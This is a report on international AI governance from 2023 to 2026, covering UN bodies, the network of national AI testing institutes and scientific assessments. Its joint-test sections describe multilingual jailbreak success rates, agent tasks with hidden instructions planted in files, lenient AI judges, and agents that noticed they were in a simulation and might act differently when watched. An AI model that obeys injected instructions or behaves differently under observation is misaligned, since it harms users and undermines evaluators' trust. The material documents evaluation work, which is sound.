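A central body has more authority than separate agreements do. The World Trade Organization is powerful enough that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Without a central body, agreements can work against each other. From 1987, the treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, in place of the chemicals it restricted. Governments took almost three decades to agree on a correction.

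A single body is also cheaper to take part in and easier to staff. Poor countries and charities cannot send people to meetings all over the world, and several AI organisations must each hire from the same small pool of experts.

Central institutions, however, take a long time to build. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on a 26 percent cut in tariffs after eight months, while the trade round that began in 1986, with 125 parties, took 91 months to achieve a 38 percent cut. The later round also covered many more subjects, so the number of countries explains only part of the delay. Cihon and colleagues expected AI talks to be especially slow, because a few states have far more at stake than the others and private companies hold much of the expertise.

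A single body can also fail in ways that are hard to repair. Companies that want to capture it have only one target to lobby. If it is badly designed, it may survive for decades and block better efforts, which Cihon and colleagues call "a fate worse than fragmentation". They acknowledge that powerful companies and governments can also capture a scattered system, because they can afford to send people to every meeting.

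Strict rules also keep powerful states from joining, but rules weak enough to attract everyone may achieve little. The negotiators of the Paris Agreement left out most legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, and the country later withdrew anyway. With several smaller agreements, a powerful state that rejects one can still join another.

Some effects of having several bodies could be good or bad. A state that dislikes one forum can take an issue to another, as rich countries did when they moved talks on intellectual property to organisations that suited them better. But campaigners against landmines used the same tactic to get a ban when the official talks had stalled. Cihon and colleagues did not take a side, and recommended monitoring whether the existing bodies contradicted one another, coordinated, and filled gaps without being told to.

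The Carnegie Endowment later predicted that several overlapping institutions would emerge, but that prediction does not show that such an arrangement would work. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) offers more of a mechanism, in which accredited private or public assessors would certify individual AI systems and countries would recognise one another's certificates through two existing accreditation networks, IAF and ILAC. Companies could then avoid repeating some tests for each market, and governments could encourage certification by favouring certified systems in their own purchases.

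This is a convincing way to handle ordinary commercial products, and it would not require a new world organisation. But like aviation-style market exclusion, it does not cover models that a company uses only in-house, because they have no customers to ask for a certificate.

Evidence gathered by the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI suggests that by 2024 international AI governance efforts were growing quickly but were not well coordinated. The main international standards organisations had adopted 117 AI standards by June 2024, about twice as many as in 2022, but had no agreed definitions of words such as "safety" and "fairness". Only the seven G7 countries took part in all seven of the non-UN initiatives that the advisory body sampled, while 118 countries took part in none, including 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group.

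Better coordination could solve the problem of definitions without a central regulator. The absence of some countries is a stronger argument for a body open to all, though such a body could simply be a forum for discussion. The case for a single authority is strongest for enforcement, because a developer could otherwise move to whichever country had the loosest rules, but states are least willing to accept one for that purpose.

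### The UN advisory body's answer

Guterres set up his advisory body in October 2023. The United Nations chose 39 members from 33 countries out of more than 2,000 nominations, and they served as individuals, not as representatives of their governments or employers. They published their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024 (United Nations (2024)). It represented a majority consensus, so members did not have to endorse every point. It made seven recommendations:

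| Recommendation | Intended work |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities and risks, with shorter reports on urgent issues |
| Policy dialogue | Hold meetings twice a year where governments and others compare rules and can share news of serious incidents |
| Standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and standards, and identify gaps |
| Capacity development network | Link training centres and give researchers access to experts, computing and data |
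| Global fund | Pay for shared computing, data and testing tools where countries cannot afford them |
| Data framework | Agree on principles and model contracts for the data used to train AI |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support the other six and advise the Secretary-General |

None of these bodies would check whether a state or company was keeping its promises. The advisory body considered a stronger agency with monitoring, verification and enforcement powers, but reported that the case for one "has not been made thus far". It also found little support among member states for an expensive new organisation, and wanted proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year.

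Only the first of those reasons is about AI itself. Governments might have refused to pay for an agency even if the evidence of danger had been overwhelming, which would have given the advisory body similar practical reasons to propose something smaller. Its report is therefore better evidence of what states would accept in 2024 than of what the risks required.

The High-Level Advisory Body on AI said that if the risks became more acute or the stakes rose, AI might need an institution with more money and authority, able to verify compliance, enforce rules and respond to emergencies. Its report compares this with the world wars, which led to the modern international system, and with increasingly powerful weapons, which led to limits on their spread. These precedents are not very reassuring, because governments built those institutions after the damage or the danger was plain. Agreeing that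 a risk has become "more acute" could also take years if companies hold most of the evidence.

Member states quickly took up the two recommendations that demanded the least of them, a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance. According to the OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025), the report's proposals helped inspire the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement that UN members adopted in September 2024. The compact included commitments to both, and the General Assembly established them in August 2025.

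Governments were more cautious about the other proposals. In the compact, they asked the Secretary-General for options for voluntary financing instead of creating a global fund. They also passed data governance to a working group and encouraged standards organisations to cooperate. In 2025 the UN opened an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which does some of the coordination that the advisory body wanted from an AI office but also covers other technologies.

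## The network of AI safety institutes and its joint tests, 2023 to 2026

An informal network of national institutes is the closest governments have come to testing AI models internationally. Its members have published three joint tests since 2024. The institutes learned a good deal from these tests about how to measure a model, but little about whether any particular model is safe.

### From Bletchley to San Francisco

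In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. The summit led to a scientific review called the International AI Safety Report and to the first two AI safety institutes, one British and one American. TIME reported that the two governments announced their institutes around the time of the summit because they wanted the technical capacity to evaluate the most advanced models themselves.

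At the Seoul AI summit on 21 May 2024, governments issued a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, announced a network of institutes. The statement became the network's founding document, but signing it did not guarantee membership. Italy and Germany signed and were potential members, but Kenya became the last founding member instead, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

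The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as its first chair (ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024)). The ten founding members, which were also its members in July 2026, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the network's *Mission Statement*, they planned to work on research, testing, common guidance and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development. The U.S. Department of Commerce also announced a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI and more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images.

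Outside advisers Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) recommended in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the network focus on urgent topics on which the institutes could achieve more together than separately. They particularly suggested seeking agreement on safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they will handle dangerous capabilities. The network's most visible work has instead been its joint tests.

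| | Pilot, late 2024 | Multilingual test, early 2025 | Agent test, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Three institutes ran it | Nine members, plus US input on cybersecurity | Nine members, without the US |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two in each of two strands, all unnamed |
| Languages | 14, in one benchmark | 10 | 9, in one strand |
| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | 699 prompts on five kinds of harm; cybersecurity tasks | 156 fraud and data-leak tasks per language; 119 cybersecurity tasks |
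| Scoring | Automatic marking | An AI judge, checked by people | People, compared with two AI judges; success rates for cybersecurity |

### The 2024 pilot

The British, American and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot in October and November 2024 to find out whether three teams testing the same model would get the same result. They chose a Meta model that anyone can download. The benchmarks were easy, and the network acknowledged that two were probably too easy to separate good models from better ones, but this hardly mattered for comparing the teams' results.

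The three teams' scores differed at first. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Singapore's team recorded a score of 89.9 percent, Britain's 94.8 and America's 96.4, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams had used the same eight examples. After comparing code and transcripts, they traced the gap to the limit on the length of the model's output and the way their programs extracted the final answer from it.

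Suppose the right answer to a problem is 1,200. If the model reasons at length and hits the limit before it reaches the answer, the marking program finds no answer and gives no mark. If the model writes "$1,200" and the program stops reading at the comma, it records the answer as 1 and marks it wrong. After the teams aligned their settings, Singapore's score for the same model rose by 6.3 percentage points to 96.2 percent.

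The reading-comprehension test, SQuAD 2.0, produced an even larger gap for a different reason. It includes questions that the accompanying text cannot answer, to see whether the model will make something up. Its F1 score combines precision (how much of what the model answered was right) with recall (how much of the right answer it gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The model scored 82.7 in the American team's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. The scores differed because of the teams' instructions to the model, not because of mistakes. The American team had spent more time on its instructions and asked the model to reason before answering, while the other two had given it basic instructions.

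A tester's effort to get the best out of a model matters more in tests of a dangerous capability than in tests of reading comprehension. A tester who makes little effort will get a low score. On a weapons test that score looks reassuring, but a determined attacker might make the effort that the tester did not.

Only the American institute ran the third benchmark, which covered 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The American team gave all its worked examples in English, so the test's design may partly explain the result. Members concluded that native speakers should help with such tests, and native speakers helped with the next one.

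### Ten languages and a lenient judge

The second exercise tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. ("LLM" stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Singapore ran the prompts, which covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking" (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules). A third AI model judged whether each response was acceptable. People at the institutes then checked the responses, and their verdict replaced the model's when the two differed.

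People accepted 85.1 percent of one model's responses and 73.7 percent of the other's. The exercise named both models but did not identify which model received which score. Most other languages did slightly worse than English, and all were within about 10 to 15 percent of it. On privacy, however, English did worse than other languages.

The models were weakest against jailbreaking. In Japan's analysis, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7 percent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 percent in English. For the other model, the figures were 33 and 23 percent. A company that tested the first model only in English would have badly underestimated how easily Japanese speakers could jailbreak it.

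The AI judge turned out to be too lenient. Japan's team compared its verdicts with those of people on 400 Japanese responses from each model:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, caught by the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Of these, missed by the judge | 40 | 19 |

The judge rated 90 percent of the first model's responses acceptable, while people rated 80 percent acceptable. The judge never rejected a response that people had accepted, so the Japanese team thought it showed promise as a screening tool. That seems generous, since a screening tool is meant to catch bad responses and the judge missed 59 out of 111. The people checking the responses could also see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree.

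The judge most often missed responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. For example, when asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test, the model mentioned possible legal problems but also explained what the sample would need. The judge accepted the response because it was factual and included a warning, but the human reviewer thought it encouraged the test.

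Translation could change what a prompt was testing. An English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, "copy", which sounds innocent. A model that helped in Malay and refused in English would have looked less safe in Malay, even though the two requests were different. Differences in law caused a similar problem, which Canada's Cantonese reviewer found in a prompt that treated T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as protected by copyright. Under Canadian law, which the reviewer was applying, the copyright had expired in 2016.

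A model can also pass a test through incompetence. In one French test, the model was supposed to refuse to discuss space travel. It was asked to decode a hidden question about the first crewed Moon landing, but wrongly decoded it as a question about the world's largest country, and so passed without recognising the forbidden topic.

The exercise also had a cybersecurity strand. Britain ran Mistral Large on two benchmarks, one of them from France, with ten attempts at each task. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the teams saved time by agreeing on prompts beforehand, which they had not done for the pilot. It gives no success rates for the cybersecurity strand.

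### Testing agents

AI agents can use tools to send emails, search files or move money, so a failure may have direct consequences. The second exercise included 40 cybersecurity tasks for agents, and the third was entirely about agents. The network published the third exercise's results in July 2025, when members met in Vancouver (European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025)).

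Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task. In some, the user openly asked for something harmful. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained hidden instructions, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The remaining tasks were innocent but easy to handle carelessly, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password. All the tools were simulated, so no money could move.

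The larger model, whose weights were not public, passed 46 percent of tasks on average, ranging from 33 to 57 percent across the nine languages. The smaller, open model averaged 23 percent. Both did worse than the models in the conversation test, but that test used different models and tasks.

An agent could fail these tests by refusing an innocent request or being unable to use its tools, as well as by doing harm. In English, about 30 percent of the innocent tasks ended in a failure of execution. A single pass rate therefore mixes safety with competence, and Seah and colleagues suggest reporting each kind of task separately.

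The sample was small too. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46 percent has a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points either way, not counting translation mistakes or differences between reviewers. Each result also came from a single run. Many of the differences between languages could easily be due to chance.

Canada's work on Farsi shows that a higher pass rate on a safety test may reflect a lack of skill. On some tasks, agents scored better at resisting hidden instructions in Farsi than in English. But the Canadian team found that the agents often started harmful tasks in Farsi and could not use the tools well enough to finish them. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

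Some agents appeared to notice that they were in a simulation. One was told to invent a person and apply for a US Social Security number. It complied, and added that it was "crucial to use such simulations responsibly and ethically". In English, reviewers counted at least two such cases for the larger model and five for the smaller one. This makes the test a poorer guide to real use, since an agent that notices the simulation may be more willing to do harm than it would be in a real bank, or may behave better because it suspects that someone is watching.

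AI judges were even less reliable at assessing agents than at assessing conversations. Depending on the language, one judge's verdicts differed from people's on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, and the other's on 23 to 41 percent. In one case, a judge identified that an agent had begun a harmful task but still recorded an "outright refusal".

Britain led the cybersecurity strand and ran its tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office, using an American implementation of one benchmark. Two open models had to break into practice systems to find hidden strings of text. With standard prompts, they succeeded in 67.5 and 56.5 percent of attempts on the easier benchmark, Intercode. On Cybench, which contains professional-level tasks, they succeeded in 10.5 and 8.2 percent.

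The teams then changed one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), produced almost no extra successes. Removing a programming tool had little effect because the agents found ways to work without it. Temperature, the randomness setting, mattered for one model, labelled E, whose score on Intercode fell by about 39 percent as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. The report's closing advice on temperature names the other model by mistake.

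In about half the Intercode tasks, a model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. If an agent has a 30 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. An average success rate of 30 percent would therefore understate the danger from a hacker who can try again.

Faults in the test environment also lowered the scores, making the models look less capable than they were. The instructions for one task gave the wrong file name, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13 percent of one model's failed Intercode attempts and 40 percent of the other's, though not all of those faults caused the failure.

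### New names and new remits

Governments were changing the institutes' purposes while these tests were under way. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and focused it more on national security (BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science*). The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to test advanced models, so the change narrowed the subjects it covered more than its methods.

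In June 2025 the American institute, part of the US standards agency NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry write voluntary standards. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the centre takes part in the network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Those aims are hard to reconcile with ever admitting China to the network.

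In December 2025, the network became the last of the three bodies to drop "safety" from its name. At a meeting in San Diego, members confirmed that it would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on 9 December, says the change reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

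The new name is in one sense more accurate than the old one, because the joint tests had always been mainly about measurement, and the pilot's organisers had said outright that they were not looking for new safety results. But the network's stated purpose did change. In 2024 the founders spoke of advancing AI safety, whereas the 2025 announcement stressed public trust, adoption and new jobs. This could make it awkward for the network to publish results that discourage adoption.

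In 2026 the network turned to written guidance. It published a list of agreed practices and open questions in February, and its members met in Seoul in July as they completed their first full guide. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the Seoul meeting, mentions several new publications but no fourth joint test.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments. Much of its advice fits the lessons of the joint tests. Evaluators should mark every model's answers in the same way, but may need to adapt the prompts to find out the most a model can do. They should also compare an automated judge's marks with people's on a representative sample. This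 check would have exposed the lenient judge in the Japanese test.

But the guide covers only automated tests, mostly of capability. It leaves out tests of agents and of how a model tends to behave, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of whether a model helps people do something they otherwise could not. A government worried about weapons or loss of control would most want these tests. An evaluator who followed the guide might still not know how easily a criminal could misuse the model. Members plan further guidance, especially on agents.

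### What an informal network can and cannot do

The network has no treaty, headquarters or common budget, so members divide the work. In the language tests, for example, Singapore ran the prompts, Canada handled Farsi and Telugu, and Kenya handled Kiswahili.

The network also has no right of access to any company's models. Every model it has named in a joint test was one that anyone could download. Some institutes have tested unreleased models under their own voluntary agreements with companies. The EU is a partial exception because its AI Act lets the AI Office demand access to general-purpose models, but the office cannot pass that power on to the other nine members.

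China attended the Bletchley summit but is not a member of the network, as Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* noted. Members can still download and test open Chinese models, and Australia supplied the Mandarin expertise for the joint tests. But testing these models doesn't show members what Chinese companies are building before release, or let them compare methods with Chinese testers. If the two sides disagreed about whether a model was dangerous, they would have no shared measurements to start from.

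There is a good case for keeping the network informal. The institutes published their first joint results six months after the Seoul statement, while UNESCO's small centre in Ljubljana took more than two years to set up. A treaty would also have had to define what to test, and a definition written in 2024 might have covered chatbots but not agents. The network moved from testing chatbots to testing agents in a few months, without asking any parliament for approval.

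One objection is that a network this loose depends on the goodwill of companies and on who wins elections. The United States led the launch, but after its change of government in January 2025 it did not appear among the participants in the agent test. It remained in the network, however. American representatives attended the directors' meeting that July, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025), and the American centre hosted it in San Diego.

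The network survived the change, perhaps because it required so little of its members. A treaty would not necessarily have bound the United States more firmly, since states can withdraw from treaties. It also would not have given the institutes access to companies' models unless members had changed their own laws.

The informal arrangement seems about right for work on methods. Institutes do not need a treaty to discover, for example, that two marking programs read a comma differently. The arrangement is much less suited to warning the public that a particular company's new model is dangerous, because the company could refuse access, and a government that disliked the finding could tell its institute to stop taking part. The agent test did not name its models, which is reasonable in an exercise about methods, but people choosing a model could not use the results.

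### A regional network in Southeast Asia

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is building a regional version, the ASEAN AI Safety Network, or ASEAN AI Safe. In August 2025, ASEAN's secretary-general called it the first AI safety network with regional endorsement and expected it to be formally established by early 2026 (Kao, 2025, *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit*). At their summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, ASEAN leaders adopted a declaration to set it up (ASEAN, 2025).

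Members of ASEAN's AI Safety Network plan mainly to share knowledge, coordinate research and help one another develop national and regional safeguards. ASEAN's leaders left ministers to decide how the network would operate and who would pay for it, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*.

The ASEAN AI Safety Network, unlike the wider network, is to have a permanent secretariat, which Malaysia offered to host. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, argued that ASEAN should pursue ethics and safety alongside economic gains, and presented the network as a way to "translate our shared principles into concrete action" (MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety*). Malaysia also expects foreign governments, companies and universities to help with training and research.

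Two days after the summit, the minister said that the headquarters would open early the next year (Engku Ab Latif, *ASEAN AI Safety Network Regional HQ To Be Established In Kuala Lumpur*, 2025). On 17 January 2026, he announced that ASEAN's digital ministers had endorsed the declaration and that the secretariat "will be based" in Kuala Lumpur (Bernama, *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur*, 2026). The secretariat was still only planned at that point.

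The wider network's 2025 exercises included Malay once and did not include Indonesian, Thai or Vietnamese, so the regional network has useful testing to do. Singapore belongs to both networks and has already led two multilingual tests, so it could supply the software and the marking guides. Its neighbours would need to provide people who speak the languages well enough to notice translation errors, such as "forge" being translated as "copy".

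## Scientific reports and the United Nations panel and dialogue, 2023 to 2026

Governments can learn from a joint test how a few models behaved, but they also need to know what the research as a whole shows, and most have no testing institute to ask. Since 2023 they have also given international bodies the jobs of scientific assessment and political dialogue. Scientists now write one assessment that grew out of the Bletchley summit and another for the whole UN. The UN also holds an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

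### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 wanted a shared account of what scientists know about advanced AI. Britain commissioned the report, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The first edition appeared in January 2025. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), covers evidence published before December 2025. It came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before an AI summit in India (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026).

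A team of more than 30 people writes the report. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and then three groups read the combined text: an Expert Advisory Panel, a set of senior researchers, and reviewers from civil society and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers decide which comments to accept. Bengio and colleagues explain that 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member of the advisory panel. China, India and Saudi Arabia nominated members, but the United States did not. The nominees give only technical comments. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, but they do not approve this report that way.

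The team also publishes shorter Key Updates between editions. The second, in late 2025, covered risk management. The number of AI companies with a risk management framework had more than doubled that year, but it was still uncertain how well the frameworks worked (AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*).

The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly so that it would complement the UN's new panel.

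Bengio and colleagues found that AI was improving quickly but unevenly. Agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, while leading systems still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. In one competition, an agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Several companies had added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop biological or chemical weapons. Tests had also become less reliable because models more often recognised that they were being tested, as some agents did in the institutes' joint exercise.

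These findings leave governments with what the report calls an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench rules that do not work, but harm may occur while governments wait for conclusive evidence.

The report records disagreement among experts on several important questions. Some economists expect new jobs to replace the ones that AI destroys, while others think that employment and wages could fall substantially. Nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in cybersecurity. For progress up to 2030, the report uses four OECD scenarios that range from stagnation to acceleration. Such wide ranges reflect the uncertainty honestly, but a minister could use them to support almost any policy. The report reaches a firmer conclusion about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. The systems of 2025 could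 not do this, but they were getting better at the relevant skills.

### How the UN got its own panel

UN members promised a scientific panel in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, as the UN's advisory body had recommended, and then took almost a year to agree on its terms. Oweke, who negotiated on behalf of 134 developing countries, describes the main dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and to play a larger part in nominating its experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep large technology companies at a distance, but they could not agree on detailed procedures, so they left most procedures out of the terms.

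The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution created both the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue.

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends 40 candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. At most two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. There were more than 2,600 candidates for the first panel, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

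On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. The Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, citing the nominee's close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The panel nevertheless includes two Americans, the most the rules allow, and two members from China.

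The panel reviews existing research and does no testing. Its annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can report that a safeguard fails but should not tell governments to ban the product. The resolution gives the panel no right to see companies' data and limits it to non-military AI. The members take this limit to exclude malicious uses of chemical and biological technology where these concern the military. That boundary will be hard to apply, because the same model could help an army or a terrorist make a pathogen.

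### The panel's first report

The panel's members first met in March 2026. They finished the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in three months, over one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. The UN released it on 1 July and expects the first comprehensive report in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

The panel's report covers many more topics than the Safety Report, including farming, education, human rights and children. The panel stresses how few countries and companies control the technology. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15 percent, and all other countries share the remaining 10 percent. Companies also control much of the evidence. Government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, so assurance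 that a model is safe "largely depends on developer goodwill".

The panel cannot yet say with confidence whether the time AI saves on individual tasks will add up to faster economic growth, or how much AI raises the risk that someone deliberately causes a pandemic. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company promises, and found little evidence about which ones work.

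Some of the panel's reasoning is loose. It cites a relative fall of roughly 15 percent in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect. It treats the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different results under different institutions. That may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence because the American figure covers only young workers.

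A week after the report's release, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised it in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They point out that the panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions, and published no declarations of its members' interests. The panel is supposed to document scientific disagreement, but it reported a "broad consensus" without showing who disagreed about what. It also warned that companies test their own products, yet relied heavily on evidence from those companies or from groups close to them.

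Tucker and colleagues say that none of this proves improper influence, and Dignum sat on the advisory body that recommended the panel, so the criticism is not hostile to the idea of a panel. Their remedies include a published method for handling disagreement, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and pooled funding in place of donations from single governments. The panel could adopt the first of these before its 2027 report with little difficulty, and it has good reason to, since by Oweke's count four of its 40 members have their main job at a large American technology company. People who build AI systems know things that outsiders don't, but readers need to know when those members recused themselves.

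### Independence, speed and reach

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Global Digital Compact, September 2024 |
| Experts | Independent writers, with advisers from 29 countries and three organisations | 40 members, whom the General Assembly appoints |
| Secretariat | UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec | UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates it |
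| Subject | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI |
| From mandate to first report | 14 months | 21 months, including about three months of work by the panel |
| Main audience | Governments at the AI summits | All 193 UN members |

Neither the Safety Report nor the UN panel needs governments to approve its text, so both have more freedom than the climate panel. The Safety Report depends on Britain, which commissioned it. Nine of the 14 people in its secretariat work for the British institute, and the report could suffer serious damage if the British government lost interest. The UN panel has a broader base but must find donors, and its secretariat belongs to a UN office that has its own policies to promote.

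Both are slow relative to AI, though faster than climate science, where a full cycle takes six or seven years. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, task length grows between 3.3-fold (2^(12/7)) and eightfold (2^(12/4)) in a year, so an annual report on capabilities will be badly out of date before the next one appears. Short updates are the obvious remedy, and the Safety Report's team used them to follow companies' safeguards. The UN panel can issue thematic briefs, but the first topics it has suggested include the environment and child safety, where evidence changes more slowly than it does for capabilities.

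The UN panel has the wider reach, because it presents its report at the Global Dialogue and can discuss its work with the General Assembly up to twice a year. A country that has never attended an AI summit can therefore question the scientists directly. The Safety Report covers a narrower subject in more depth. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had recommended roughly this division of labour, arguing that a single organisation producing both reports might lose speed, focus and independence on the most advanced systems. It also wanted the narrower report to have a permanent home and wider membership, and suggested the network of safety institutes as a possible host.

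The Safety Report and the UN panel are less separate than the table suggests. Bengio also co-chairs the panel, with the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa. Two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report, and the panel cites that report repeatedly. Governments should therefore not count points on which the two reports agree, such as the poor state of safety testing, as separately confirmed.

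### The Global Dialogue in Geneva and New York

The Global Dialogue takes place each year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments attend alongside companies, researchers and campaigners. The co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards.

Delegations from 163 countries came to the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. More than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*). IT-Online reported that Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the co-chairs, had hoped the session would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where states signed the UN Charter in 1945.

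The session's main product was the co-chairs' summary. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence". The first three, which few if any governments would dispute, are that AI has great promise and wide-ranging effects, that countries have very unequal means to develop and govern it, and that human rights matter throughout, particularly the protection of children. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

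In six months of preparatory consultations, the organisers received over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that ranked capacity building first, while most of the others put safety first, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The governments' ranking is understandable, since few have a frontier developer to supervise but many are short of computing power and trained staff.

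The dialogue's second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the president of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors Cha Ji-hoon of South Korea and Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026) links the role to South Korea's ambition to become one of the world's top three AI powers.

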